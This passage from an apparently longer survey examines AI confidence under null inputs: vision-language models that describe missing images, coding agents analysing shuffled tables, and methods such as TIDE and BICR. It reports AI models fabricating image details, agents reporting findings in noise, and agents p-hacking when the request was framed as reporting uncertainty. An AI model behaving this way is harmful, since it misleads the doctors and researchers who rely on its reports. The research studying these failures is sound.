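These studies measured accuracy, not confidence, but the 2025 researchers came close to testing confidence when they added "I don't know" as a fifth option for six models. On ARC, with reasoning, accuracy fell by at most 4.4 points and rose slightly for two models. Accuracy doesn't show how often the models chose the new option, because choosing it in place of a wrong guess leaves accuracy unchanged. The researchers had also told the models to use "any strategy necessary". With a more standard prompt and no fifth option, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 48.4% to 41.3%, and the researchers attribute such drops mainly to models declining to answer. Whether a model guesses or says that the question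 is missing therefore depends partly on the prompt.

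## What does a model answer when the image is missing?

A missing image is a null input that is easy to create and realistic, since users sometimes send a question without the picture it refers to. Vision-language models, which accept both images and text, often answer anyway. The fullest evidence comes from the *Mirage* study, in which Asadi and colleagues tested models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released in 2025.

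### Descriptions of images that don't exist

The researchers sent models 200 open-ended questions about images with no image attached. The questions covered 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, birds and licence plates, with ten questions in each. They used GPT-5 to judge whether each response mentioned the missing image or showed any doubt. On average, more than 60% of responses did neither.

The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro claimed to count exactly 98 people in a crowd and to read a Texas licence plate. When asked what tissue was on a slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and each listed the structures that supposedly identified it.

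The rate depends strongly on the prompt. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models reached 90% to 100%. That instruction implies that there is an image, so these rates partly reflect the prompt's false premise. The same applies to a test in which Gemini 3 Pro was asked to diagnose nonexistent medical images, 200 times for each of five image types. Disease diagnoses together outnumbered normal findings and refusals, but the prompt stated that one image was attached.

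Other tests have found much lower rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that removed all the images from questions about charts. OpenAI classified 87% of the responses from its older model o3 as deceptive, but only 9% of those from GPT-5's reasoning version. It had trained the newer model on tasks with missing inputs, including images, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) describes a study in which Siddharth Vohra collected about 11,700 responses from Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini to questions about omitted medical images. The models invented a diagnosis in 18% of the responses and declined in the rest. How often even a single model invents images varies greatly with the questions and their wording, so no one rate describes it.

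The judge also adds uncertainty because it counts a response as a mirage whenever the response neither expresses doubt nor mentions the missing image, even if it answers from general knowledge and describes nothing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* tested a smaller model with the same judging instructions against human labels for 420 responses. The smaller model flagged 96% of the responses that people considered mirages, but people agreed with only 48% of its flags. Many of those responses involved a wrong image rather than a missing one, which is harder to judge from the text alone, so the original 60% is probably less inflated than this suggests.

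### How much accuracy survives without the image?

Asadi and colleagues also gave four models six well-known tests of visual understanding, with the images or videos and without them. Their "mirage score" is accuracy without the images or videos divided by accuracy with them. It averaged 70% to 80% for the models and ranged from 60% to 99% across the tests, and medical tests were near the top of that range.

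They published enough detail to recalculate the score for three models on three of the tests. The table shows accuracy with the images and then without them:

| Test | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% → 43.8% | 63.5% → 44.9% | 68.8% → 32.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% → 43.9% | 65.9% → 49.2% | 77.8% → 37.9% |
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 76.0% → 47.9% | 68.0% → 49.6% | 81.0% → 44.6% |

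These nine mirage scores average 63%, and Gemini 3 Pro's average only 50%. If the overall averages are right, scores on the other three tests must have been higher. The researchers also say that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them. These figures contradict that claim for Gemini 3 Pro on both microscopy and medicine.

Lucky guesses also raise the mirage score. One of the six tests, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that is right 70% of the time with the scans and guesses at random without them would have a mirage score of 71%. On the five-option medical questions, random guessing gets 20%. If we subtract that from GPT-5.1's accuracy with and without images, the model keeps 53% of its above-chance accuracy when the images are missing. This is lower than its mirage score of 67%, but still high for questions that are supposed to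 require an image.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 3B, a small text-only model, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA without the images. ReXVQA is a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On test questions it hadn't seen, the model beat all the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

The small model could outscore the radiologists without being good at radiology. It had practised on the test's own style of question, an advantage the radiologists presumably lacked. If the wording of a question or its options gives away the answer often enough, a model can learn the pattern from 100,000 examples. The result shows that a score above the radiologists' on this test is no evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

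### Leaving the image out or telling the model to guess

People who build visual tests often look for flawed questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. If the guess is right, they remove or rewrite the question. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with silent omission, in which the usual prompt is sent without the image. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three tests in the table when told to guess than with silent omission. It did better with silent omission in 23 of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, worse in five and equally well in two. A split that uneven would occur by chance about once in a thousand times.

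Instructed guessing therefore misses some questions that a model can answer without the image, and a test filtered this way may still contain many of them. The researchers think that a model answering as if there were an image uses hidden patterns in the questions, while one told to guess reasons more cautiously from the plain meaning of the text. That may be right, but they tested one model with one added instruction, and they also had it explain its choice. Either the instruction to guess or the request for an explanation could have affected the answers.

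Telling the model that the image is missing also makes it impossible to test whether the model would notice on its own. If it lowers its confidence after reading the instruction, it has only shown that it can follow the prompt. A doctor whose upload fails without an error message needs a model that lowers its confidence without being told, and the only way to test for that is to leave out the image without saying so.

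### The B-Clean filter

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean for fairer comparisons between models. It has three main steps:

1. Give every model the whole test without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. Compare the models on the remaining questions, with the images.

For GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, this removed 77% of the microscopy questions, 74% of the medical ones and 75% of the college ones. Accuracy with images then fell in eight of nine cases. GPT-5.1's accuracy on microscopy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

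Much of the removal could be luck. With five options, a model that guesses at random gets 20% of the questions right. Three such models guessing independently would remove 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of a test, and ten would remove 89%, even if the text gave no answers away. Adding a model can only shrink the test further, so scores from different groups of models aren't comparable. The researchers acknowledge that the results are relative to the models compared.

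The filter also explains how GPT-5.1 could score below the 20% expected from guessing. When an image doesn't help, a model will often give the same answer it would have given without the image, and B-Clean keeps only questions where that answer was wrong.

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two of the three tests after filtering. The researchers take this as a sign that guessing had distorted the original ranking, but the new leads were only 2.0 points on 514 questions and 1.1 points on 428, so either swap could easily be chance. The change is clearer on the college questions, where GPT-5.1 had led by 8 points before the filter.

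B-Clean would be a bad choice for a null-input control because none of the three models answered any of the questions left in it correctly without the image, so any confidence above zero would look too high. A control needs all the questions, including those a model can guess.

### Two different failures

These results combine a problem with tests and a problem with models. A high score may not show whether a model used the images, and a model may claim to have seen an image it never received.

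Weak tests and fabricated answers can occur separately. A model could write "I can't see a scan, but C is the most common diagnosis" and get the question right, which would expose a weak test even though the model was honest. The model that read out a Texas licence plate fabricated its answer, but it had no realistic chance of being right, so no test score was inflated. Better questions would fix weak tests but would not stop fabrication.

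The *Mirage* study counts expressions of doubt but doesn't collect numerical confidence ratings, so it can't show whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy. A model that writes "the X-ray shows a fracture" might state 95% or 40% confidence if asked.

*How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) reports such numbers for images that are nearly useless. In fog with about two metres of visibility, Qwen3-VL-2B was right 22% of the time and InternVL3.5-2B 26% of the time. Under three wordings of the request, Qwen's average stated confidence was 90%, 73% and 96%, and InternVL's was 94%, 99% and 90%. Qwen's highest figure came from the wording with an instruction to give a low number if the image was too unclear. Both models are very small, and a foggy image isn't a missing one, but these caveats don't easily explain overconfidence of 51 to 74 points.

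### Looking for mirages inside the model

A model might also ignore an image that is present. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this in the activations of two models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. An answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image, so as a proxy they compared it with the model's response when the image was removed. They labeled the original answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words, and genuine if the model said it couldn't answer.

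They then had another model reword each question four times and kept the questions for which some versions led to mirage-like answers and others to genuine ones, so the two groups covered the same images and almost the same questions. Across three tests combined, a linear probe told the groups apart 72% of the time for Ovis and 61% for Qwen, where chance is 50%. A simple classifier given only the words of the answers reached 65% for Ovis and 52% for Qwen.

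The activations therefore seem to contain information that the words don't, but the advantage is only seven to nine points, and each test sample had at most 100 answers. A better text classifier might match the probes. Probes that used the change in activations when the image was added did much better, reaching 97% in one case, but they had access to the run without the image, which also determined the label.

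More fundamentally, if a model guesses "normal" without a chest X-ray and says "normal" after examining a healthy one, its answer is labeled mirage-like even though it may have read the X-ray correctly.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores the image. In the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. As evidence, they compare the probability that Ovis gave to the right answer after reading the question with the probability after reading only "What is the answer?" The question typically made the right answer about three times as likely on MMMU-Pro, but about a third less likely on VQA-RAD, where the probes generally worked best. So VQA-RAD mirages probably don't come from clues in the text. This doesn't show that the model imagines a scan, and the researchers present the idea as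 a hypothesis.

### Why ordinary training allows it

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* offers two explanations based on how developers train these models. The first is that ignoring the image may cost a model very little. Training minimizes logarithmic loss, and the researchers prove that

lowest loss without using the image − lowest loss using it = I(answer; image | question).

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the image reveals about the answer once the question is known. Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question is "no" 95% of the time and the image always settles it. A model that ignores the image and always gives "no" a 95% probability has an average loss of 0.20, while a model that reads the image perfectly has a loss of 0. If the answers were evenly split, a model that ignored the image and gave each answer a 50% probability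 would have a loss of 0.69.

This can only be part of the explanation, because in some of the study's subject areas a model that ignored the image would be much less accurate.

The second explanation is that the training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so the loss doesn't depend on how a model responds in those cases. The researchers suppose that the model substitutes the image the question makes most likely.

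Their remedy, TIDE, has two stages. In the first, the part of the model that connects images to text learns to match each question with its own image instead of wrong ones. The second pairs each question with its own image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. The model learns to answer when it has the correct image and to decline in the other three cases.

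On 1,000 test questions, TIDE lowered the mirage rate on black and wrong images in all 15 of its training runs, which covered ten models. Rates ranged from 45% to 88% before training and from 3% to 18% afterwards. The next table shows which examples mattered when the researchers used only the second stage on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The first three columns of figures are mirage rates, and the last is how often the model declined to answer despite having the right image.

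| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image, same kind | Wrong image, different kind | Declined with the right image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Right images only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Right and black images | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Right images and unanswerable text questions | 91% | 72% | 69% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds of image | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |

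These results fit the second explanation well. Extra training on only right images made the model answer almost everything, and training with black images did not improve how it handled wrong ones. The results support the first explanation less, because the first stage alone raised the mirage rate from 45% to 73%, even though it was meant to make the model use the image.

The drawback is that the model declines too often. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rejected between 3.5% and 25% of the right images across four full training runs. One run of InternVL3-8B rejected 44%, and its accuracy fell from 53% to 36%. A calibrated confidence number would be more flexible than learned refusals, because users could set their own threshold, but TIDE doesn't train one.

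### A confidence estimate trained on black images

Ordinary confidence can fail to identify answers that ignore the image. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined the fifth of answers that were least sensitive to the image. For most models on HallusionBench, a test of visual errors, 25% to 30% of these answers were wrong and had confidence above the model's median.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, try to correct this with a method called BICR. They leave the vision-language model unchanged and train a small separate network to predict from its activations whether its answer will be right. During training, the network sees the activations for each question twice, once with the real image and once with a black one. Its loss has three parts:

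- a logarithmic loss for predicting right and wrong answers
- a Brier penalty
- a ranking penalty, which applies when confidence with the real image doesn't exceed confidence with the black one by a set margin.

Suppose the margin is 15 points and the network gives 80% with the real image and 75% with the black one. The 5-point gap is 10 points short of the margin, so the ranking penalty is 0.10. The penalty applies only to questions the model answered correctly, since higher confidence in a wrong answer isn't desirable. After training, the network needs only the real image.

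The researchers trained it on 20,000 everyday visual questions and tested it on 30,514 others, including medical and financial ones. These are averages over five models:

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to rate its own answer | 0.275 | 0.298 | 0.656 |
| Similar network, right and wrong answers only | 0.093 | 0.194 | 0.766 |
| BICR without the ranking penalty | 0.081 | 0.196 | 0.753 |
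| BICR | 0.071 | 0.184 | 0.786 |

Most of the improvement over the model's own rating comes from training on graded answers. The black images add a modest but consistent two or three points of AUROC across the five models. BICR estimates confidence before the model answers, so its estimate can't depend on which answer the model gives.

The ranking penalty also conflicts with calibration in some cases. If a model can answer a question equally well without the image, its confidence should be the same either way, but the penalty pushes the two confidence scores apart. The main tests all use real images, so they don't show whether BICR's confidence would match a model's accuracy after a failed upload.

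### Which null image?

Khanmohammadi and colleagues also retrained BICR for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with four other null images in place of the black one:

| Null image | What it keeps | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Black | nothing | 0.801 |
| Pixels of the real image in random order | its colours | 0.722 |
| Random noise | nothing, but has varied pixels | 0.704 |
| Heavily blurred real image | broad areas of colour and light | 0.701 |
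| White | nothing | 0.678 |

They conclude that a null image should contain as little information as possible. The result for the white image contradicts this, since it is as empty as the black image but performed worst.

Some details also suggest that the comparison wasn't fair. The researchers reused their earlier results for black images and reran only the other four. All four did worse than the similar network that never saw a null image, which had an AUROC of 0.772 on this model. That is odd, because the training procedure could have given the ranking penalty almost no weight if it was harmful. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.90 for black images and 0.51 to 0.54 for the others. A random ranking would score about 0.69, the share of right answers, so the lower values don't fit with AUROCs well above 0.5. The black images may have been scored differently from the rest. The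 significance test also couldn't have produced a p-value below 0.0625 with five training runs per null image.

Even a fair comparison would show only which null image is best for training BICR. As a control, a black image tests something different from a missing one, because a model can truthfully call a black image black and its software processes the image as usual.

The mere presence of an image may affect a model's confidence. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) replaced images with detailed written descriptions, and the vision-language model LLaVA became severely overconfident. Its calibration partly recovered when it instead received pictures that another model had generated from the descriptions. These pictures couldn't contain more information about the originals than the descriptions did, so the improvement probably came from simply having an image in the input.

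## Does an AI data analyst report a finding when the data are noise?

A model can often guess the answer to a question about a missing image from the question alone, but a shuffled data table gives no such clues. Shuffling each column separately leaves only chance relationships between the columns, so an analyst who reports a relationship has mistaken a coincidence for a finding.

Language models now analyze data as coding agents, which write programs, run them and use the results to decide what to do next. Given a table and a question, an agent can choose a statistical test, run it and write up a conclusion without help. The write-up may look just as polished when the table contains no pattern.

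### The shuffled-column test

Rewolinski and colleagues gave GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI, 11 published datasets. Each came with a yes-or-no question, such as whether schools with fewer students per teacher get better results. They tested each dataset in four steps:

1. Make a null version by shuffling every column separately. The averages and ranges stay the same, but one school's class sizes now sit next to another school's test scores.
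2. Prepare five variations that shouldn't change a careful analyst's conclusion. These add irrelevant columns, replace the column names with generic ones, swap the names around, or open the question with a strong opinion that the answer is yes or that it is no.
3. Run the agent 20 times with each variation on the real data and 20 times on the shuffled data, for 100 runs of each kind.
4. Collect an answer from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes) from every run.

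The type of variation explained less than 6% of the spread in the answers on every dataset, although swapping the names could lead an agent that trusts them to test the wrong column.

The agent's instructions were to answer no if the relationship lacked consistent statistical significance, and otherwise to give a higher number for a stronger relationship. An answer of 70 therefore doesn't mean a 70% chance of being right, so tests of perfect calibration don't apply.

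### The Yes check and the Overlap check

The first check tests whether the agent's average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. It uses a bootstrap, which simulates repeating the experiment 10,000 times. Each time, a computer draws 100 answers at random from the 100 real-data answers, with repeats allowed, and averages them. The p-value is essentially the share of those averages that are 50 or lower, and the dataset passes if p is below 0.05.

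The second check compares the answers on real data with those on shuffled data. Rewolinski and colleagues smooth each set of answers into a curve with an area of 1 and measure the area that lies under both:

overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

Suppose the agent always answers 30 on shuffled data, but on real data it answers 70 in 90 of 100 runs and 30 in the other 10. Ignoring the smoothing, the overlap is 0.1, on a scale from 0 (the two sets of answers have nothing in common) to 1 (they are identical). A dataset passes if the overlap is below 0.2.

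The two checks together give four outcomes:

| | Overlap below 0.2 | Overlap of 0.2 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Average reliably above 50 | The yes is stable | The yes may not come from the data |
| Average not reliably above 50 | Some signal, but too little for a yes | No support for a yes |

The overlap ignores direction, so the lower left outcome needs careful interpretation. If the real data clearly showed that children make affairs more likely, an agent asked whether children make them less likely might answer 5 on the real data and 30 on noise. The overlap would be small, but the signal would support answering no.

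The researchers replaced the outcome in each dataset with an artificial one to see whether the checks respond to real patterns. When the other columns explained none of the artificial outcome's variation, every dataset failed both checks. The answers generally rose when the columns explained 1% or 10% of the variation, except on two questions where the pattern ran in the opposite direction to the one in the question.

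### Results on 11 datasets

| Question | Average answer, shuffled | Average answer, real | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an instructor's beauty affect student ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.000 | both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 26.5 | 93.9 | 0.019 | both |
| Do dark-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.052 | both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 | 70.0 | 0.069 | both |
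| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.102 | both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.280 | Yes only |
| Do group size and location decide fights between monkey groups? | 24.5 | 29.9 | 0.540 | neither |
| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.549 | neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help dyslexic readers? | 24.6 | 21.4 | 0.681 | neither |
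| Do children make extramarital affairs less likely? | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.746 | neither |
| Do culture and age affect whether children copy a majority? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.842 | neither |

The agent's average answer on shuffled data was never above 32, so it usually found nothing in noise. Individual runs were less reliable. If the answers were normally distributed with the published averages and standard deviations, about 15% would be above 50 on the question about affairs and 18% on the question about copying a majority, though the true distribution may differ. By comparison, an analyst who correctly tested one relationship at the 5% level would report a relationship in about 5% of shuffled tables.

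The average answers on the real data are similar for the mortgage and school datasets, at 53.5 and 55.8. The school dataset has the lower p-value on the Yes check (0.0016 against 0.023) but the higher overlap (0.280 against 0.102). Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that the yes answer is grounded in the data for mortgages but not clearly so for schools.

The published numbers for the schools data suggest a less serious problem. The answers on shuffled data averaged 17 with a standard deviation of 11, so at most about 10% of them can have reached 50. Most of the overlap must therefore come from runs that answered no on the real data, not from runs that answered yes on shuffled data. Perhaps some runs adjusted for differences such as family income and found no effect of class size, while others didn't adjust and found one. If so, the agent was inconsistent about a real pattern, which is a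 different fault from seeing patterns in noise.

Both classifications also depend on the threshold. The mortgages would fail the Overlap check at a threshold of 0.1, and the schools would pass it at 0.3.

A user who ran the agent only once could have got a yes on any of the 11 datasets. For eight of them, five to ten runs were enough to match the classification from all 100 runs more than 95% of the time. The schools dataset needed about 50 runs to match it even half the time. The mortgage dataset needed about 100, which is all the runs there were, so its classification may not have settled at all. Very few runs can also make a result look more certain than it is. If two runs both give answers above 50, every bootstrap average is above 50, and the p-value is tiny.

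Repeating the analysis only gives a better estimate of what the agent tends to answer. The agent analyses the same real table in every run, so if the table contains a chance pattern, it may well find that pattern in all 100 runs.

A yes also doesn't mean the relationship is large enough to matter. When the researchers replaced the shuffled baseline with data in which the other columns explained 1% of the outcome, the agent's average answer was already above 50 for the mortgage and footballer datasets, and these two no longer counted as passing.

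### Two ways to find something in noise

Rewolinski and colleagues read the reports in which the agent gave a strong yes on shuffled data. At least one of two errors explained the vast majority of them.

The first error was misunderstanding statistical significance. In one shuffled version of the affairs data, 25.7% of people without children had had an affair, compared with 24.7% of those with children. The agent calculated p-values far above 0.05 (0.78, and 0.87 after adjusting for other factors), but it wrote that the data provided evidence for the effect and answered 80.

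The second error was trying several tests and relying on the most favourable one. On shuffled data about children at eight sites, the agent tested whether the children copied other people at all and whether they preferred to copy the majority. Age had no clear effect on either outcome, and site had no clear effect on whether children copied at all. But some sites differed in preference for the majority, with a lowest p-value of about 0.006, and the agent answered 70.

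With eight sites, each of the two analyses compares seven sites with a reference site. If all 14 comparisons were independent, at least one would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance about half the time. They aren't independent, because an unusual reference site can make several others look different at once, so differences at several sites are even weaker evidence of a real effect. The question also made a yes more likely, because it covered both culture and age and so gave the agent several ways to reach one.

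### Can a second agent spot the unreliable results?

Asking an agent how reliable an analysis is would take much less compute than running the analysis 100 times. Rewolinski and colleagues had a supervising agent read each analysis, including its code, and estimate how many of 100 reruns with slightly different reasonable choices would give a higher answer. They compared this estimate with the share of the other runs that gave a higher answer.

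The rank correlation was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data, where 1 means two lists are in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. Most estimates were between 30 and 70, but the true shares are spread almost evenly from 0% to 100%, apart from ties, because they come from ranking 100 runs.

These correlations are worse than they may seem because the supervisor could see the answer it was judging. On any one dataset, the higher an answer is, the fewer runs have answers above it. A supervisor could therefore have ranked that dataset's runs perfectly by ignoring the code and giving lower estimates for higher answers. This rule requires no statistical skill, though it would be less exact across datasets whose typical answers differ.

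### Do human analysts do any better?

The footballer question comes from an earlier project in which 29 teams of researchers analysed the same data. Three data scientists read the teams' reports and scored them on the agent's scale. The average score was above 50 for 76% of the human reports, and 86% of the agent's answers were above 50. With only 29 human reports, a gap of ten percentage points could easily be due to chance.

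The agent's answers clustered near 70 and 40, while the human scores were more evenly spread. Scoring could explain part of that difference, since the agent rated its own conclusion and each human score averaged three outside opinions. More importantly, the human teams never analyzed shuffled data. The comparison shows that people also disagree about a real dataset, but not whether they report fewer findings than the agent when the data are noise.

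A hundred runs of one model aren't equivalent to a hundred independent analysts. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, had 150 Claude Code agents test the same six hypotheses about trading in a stock market fund. The agents often chose different measures and got different results, but the two underlying models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each had a stable style of analysis. Rerunning only one model would therefore miss some of the disagreement between the two.

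### Searching the same data for a result

An agent can produce too many false positives even if it never misreads a p-value. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 11 models in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*. They randomly assigned real records of racing drivers, advertisements, products and beer reviewers to a treatment or control group, and gave the treatment no effect. Any significant difference was therefore a false positive. Unlike shuffling every column, this method leaves all the other relationships in the data intact.

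Each model analysed 240 such experiments. In each of ten rounds, it chose which facts about the past to adjust for, such as a product's earlier sales, and then saw the estimated effect and its p-value. These adjustments are legitimate and can make an estimate more precise. After the last round, the model chose which analysis to report. According to the prompt, the product team believed the treatment worked.

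Software did the calculations, and a result counted as a false positive if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. This should happen in 5% of experiments, but it happened in 11.1% overall, and in 9.6% to 12.5% depending on the model.

Taking the best of ten independent tests would give a false positive 40% of the time. The actual rate was much lower, probably because all ten analyses used the same outcomes and the same random groups, so their results were similar. An agent that can also drop cases, switch outcomes or look at subgroups has far more ways to produce a false positive.

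He and colleagues then gave the model the data in ten batches and required it to fix its analysis of each batch before seeing the outcomes in it. The model could apply what it learned from a batch only to later ones, and the final result combined all ten. False positives fell to between 5.4% and 7.9%, or 6.8% overall. The method works because a model can't choose an analysis to suit outcomes it hasn't seen. If the groups are random, the estimate for each new batch is right on average, whatever the model's reasons for choosing its analysis.

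Search doesn't explain all of the excess over 5%, because the false positive rate was already 7.5% in each model's first analysis, which involved no search. The rate with search was about one and a half times that baseline and twice the expected 5%. The baseline may have been high by chance. If the models all analysed the same 240 random assignments, as the design suggests, a correct test would give a rate of 7.5% or more about 6% of the time.

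*Phantom Evidence* (2026) makes the general point that a negative control has to go through the whole procedure, including the rules for selecting results. A null-input control therefore has to include the model's search. If a researcher took only the analysis that the model finally reported and reran it on new random groups, it would give false positives about 5% of the time and look sound, because the rerun leaves out the search. Rewolinski and colleagues' test includes the search, since the agent starts from scratch on every shuffled table.

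### Fewer false positives or better analysis?

An agent can avoid false positives by never reporting anything, so its false positive rate needs to be compared with how often it detects real effects. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) compares the two for four agents searching for a variable that predicts investment returns. The main experiment used 350 simulated samples, each with one true predictor or none.

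All four agents reported a finding in pure noise more often than a conventional test did. At matched false positive rates, none of the three commercial agents was clearly better than the test at detecting real predictors, and the fourth, an open-weight agent, was worse. Adding one sentence that set a 5% significance level reduced the commercial agents' false positives, but also their detections of real predictors. The sentence seems to have made them more cautious but not necessarily better at telling signal from noise, much as lowering every confidence number can improve calibration without improving discrimination.

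### Asking for a significant result

People who pay for an analysis often hope for a particular answer. *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether two coding agents would p-hack, meaning search through analyses until one is statistically significant. According to *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), the experiment put the agents under increasing pressure to find something as they reanalysed four political science datasets whose published results were null or nearly so.

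The agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts. When the researchers asked directly for significant results, the agents refused and called it scientific misconduct. But when a prompt presented the same request as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents searched systematically through different analyses. The estimates grew most in studies whose design left the most choices open.

The request that worked resembles the good practice of reporting how much a result varies between reasonable analyses, which becomes misleading when researchers present only the largest estimate. Refusing requests with suspicious wording therefore offers limited protection. He and colleagues' experiments involved no improper request, because the models' assigned task was to try ten analyses and choose one.

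Opinions alone seem to have less influence. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that two studies, including the one by Asher and colleagues, found only modest shifts when a prompt merely leaned in one direction. In Rewolinski and colleagues' experiment, two of the five variations opened with a strong opinion, one for yes and one for no. The variations had a small effect, which suggests that the opinions had little influence on the agent.

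Balani and Panda tested the effect of pressure to be critical and pressure to be positive. They gave a model summaries of four invented studies and asked for a neutral reading, an honest one, a brutally critical one, or the most persuasive positive case. The model wrote 30 responses for each of the 16 combinations of study and request, and another model judged whether the conclusions were correct.

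When a large study had found no effect, the request for a positive case never led to a wrong conclusion, although 90% of the responses had an unduly positive or negative tone. When the study was too small to settle the matter, all 30 conclusions were wrong, usually because the model was too confident that there was no effect. When the effect was clear, the brutally critical prompt caused the most errors. The model wrongly cast doubt on the effect in 29 of 30 responses, compared with none under the neutral prompt. Much of this was the model following instructions, since the critical prompt had told it to look only for weaknesses. All 30 responses also concerned the same summary, and the model might have doubted a different study less often.

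## Does confidence rise and fall with the strength of the evidence?

Shuffling a table destroys all its real patterns. In a graded design, the experimenter sets how much evidence each input contains and checks whether the model's confidence changes with it. Rewolinski and colleagues did this on a small scale with their artificial outcomes. A model whose confidence depends only on whether an image is attached could pass a test that compares its answers with and without images, but it would fail a graded test.

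### Evidence plus noise

In July 2026, Kumaran and colleagues tested language models against a theory from neuroscience called statistical decision confidence. Suppose an observer has to say which of two patches, left or right, has the higher contrast. The true difference is Δ, which is positive if the right patch has more contrast. The observer perceives only

d = Δ + ε,

where ε is random noise. It chooses the right patch if d is positive and the left patch if d is negative. The further d is from zero, the more likely the choice is to be correct, so confidence depends on the size of d.

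The theory makes four predictions:

1. The observer chooses an option more often as the evidence for it gets stronger.
2. The internal signal d rises with Δ, on average.
3. Among cases with the same Δ, choices with a larger |d| are correct more often.
4. As the evidence gets stronger, confidence rises on correct choices and falls on wrong ones.

The fourth prediction follows from how errors happen. When Δ is large, the noise has to cancel all of it to produce a wrong choice, and it rarely overshoots by much. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, raising Δ from 0.5 to 2 lowers the rate of wrong choices from 31% to 2%. The average |d| falls from 0.64 to 0.37 on wrong choices and rises from 1.01 to 2.06 on correct ones.

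Calibration alone doesn't produce this pattern. Forecaster B in the running example is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence in wrong answers is 30% without the evidence and 90% with it. This is because B assigns 90% to every answer it gives with evidence, including those where the evidence misled it.

### What the logits show

Kumaran and colleagues measured logits, not stated confidence. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. They used the difference between the two answers' logits as a proxy for d. The model favours neither answer when the difference is 0, and at a difference of 2 it gives one answer about 7.4 times the probability of the other, or 88% against 12% if there are no other options.

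The main model was a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that accepts images. It always computes the same logits for the same image, so the researchers introduced noise by generating many images with different random patterns for each level of contrast difference. They also had the model compare the sizes of two circles and judge whether a shape was more angular or more round.

Qwen's logits matched all four predictions on all three tasks. On the contrast task, for each extra 0.1 of contrast difference, the size of the logit difference rose by about 0.81 when the model was right and fell by about 0.11 when it was wrong (slopes of +8.08 and −1.11). The logit difference also predicted correctness better than the contrast difference did (AUROC 0.907 against 0.864).

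Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 12B and Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results, except that Gemma 3's logit difference for wrong answers stayed flat on the contrast task. The researchers left out Gemma 4's size comparisons because the model got only 51% of them right.

A model's confidence can change as the theory predicts and still be a weak signal. Kumaran and colleagues asked Qwen which city in each of 50,000 pairs had the larger population. It was right 61.8% of the time. As predicted, its logit difference rose with the population gap on correct answers and fell on wrong ones, but the AUROC was only 0.59. The theory predicts only the direction of these changes, and with 50,000 questions even a weak signal can produce the predicted pattern.

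The predictions can also hold when the confidence level is wrong. In a follow-up, the researchers showed Qwen its own answers on the contrast task and told it to withhold any that it didn't think had a 60% chance of being correct. It withheld 87.7% of them, although 91.2% of the withheld answers were correct. Of the answers it let through, 99.95% were correct.

Kumaran and colleagues call this near-optimal, which reasonably describes which answers Qwen withheld. Withholding the answers with the smallest logit differences would have matched Qwen's decisions in 91.6% of cases, compared with about 78% for withholding answers at random at the same rate. But Qwen followed the 60% threshold very badly, since most of the answers it withheld should have passed.

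### Blurred scenes

The fourth prediction did not hold for more complex images. Kumaran and colleagues showed Qwen and Gemini 3 Flash computer-generated scenes of coloured objects and asked whether a particular object was present or whether two groups had the same number of objects. They varied the strength of the evidence by blurring the images.

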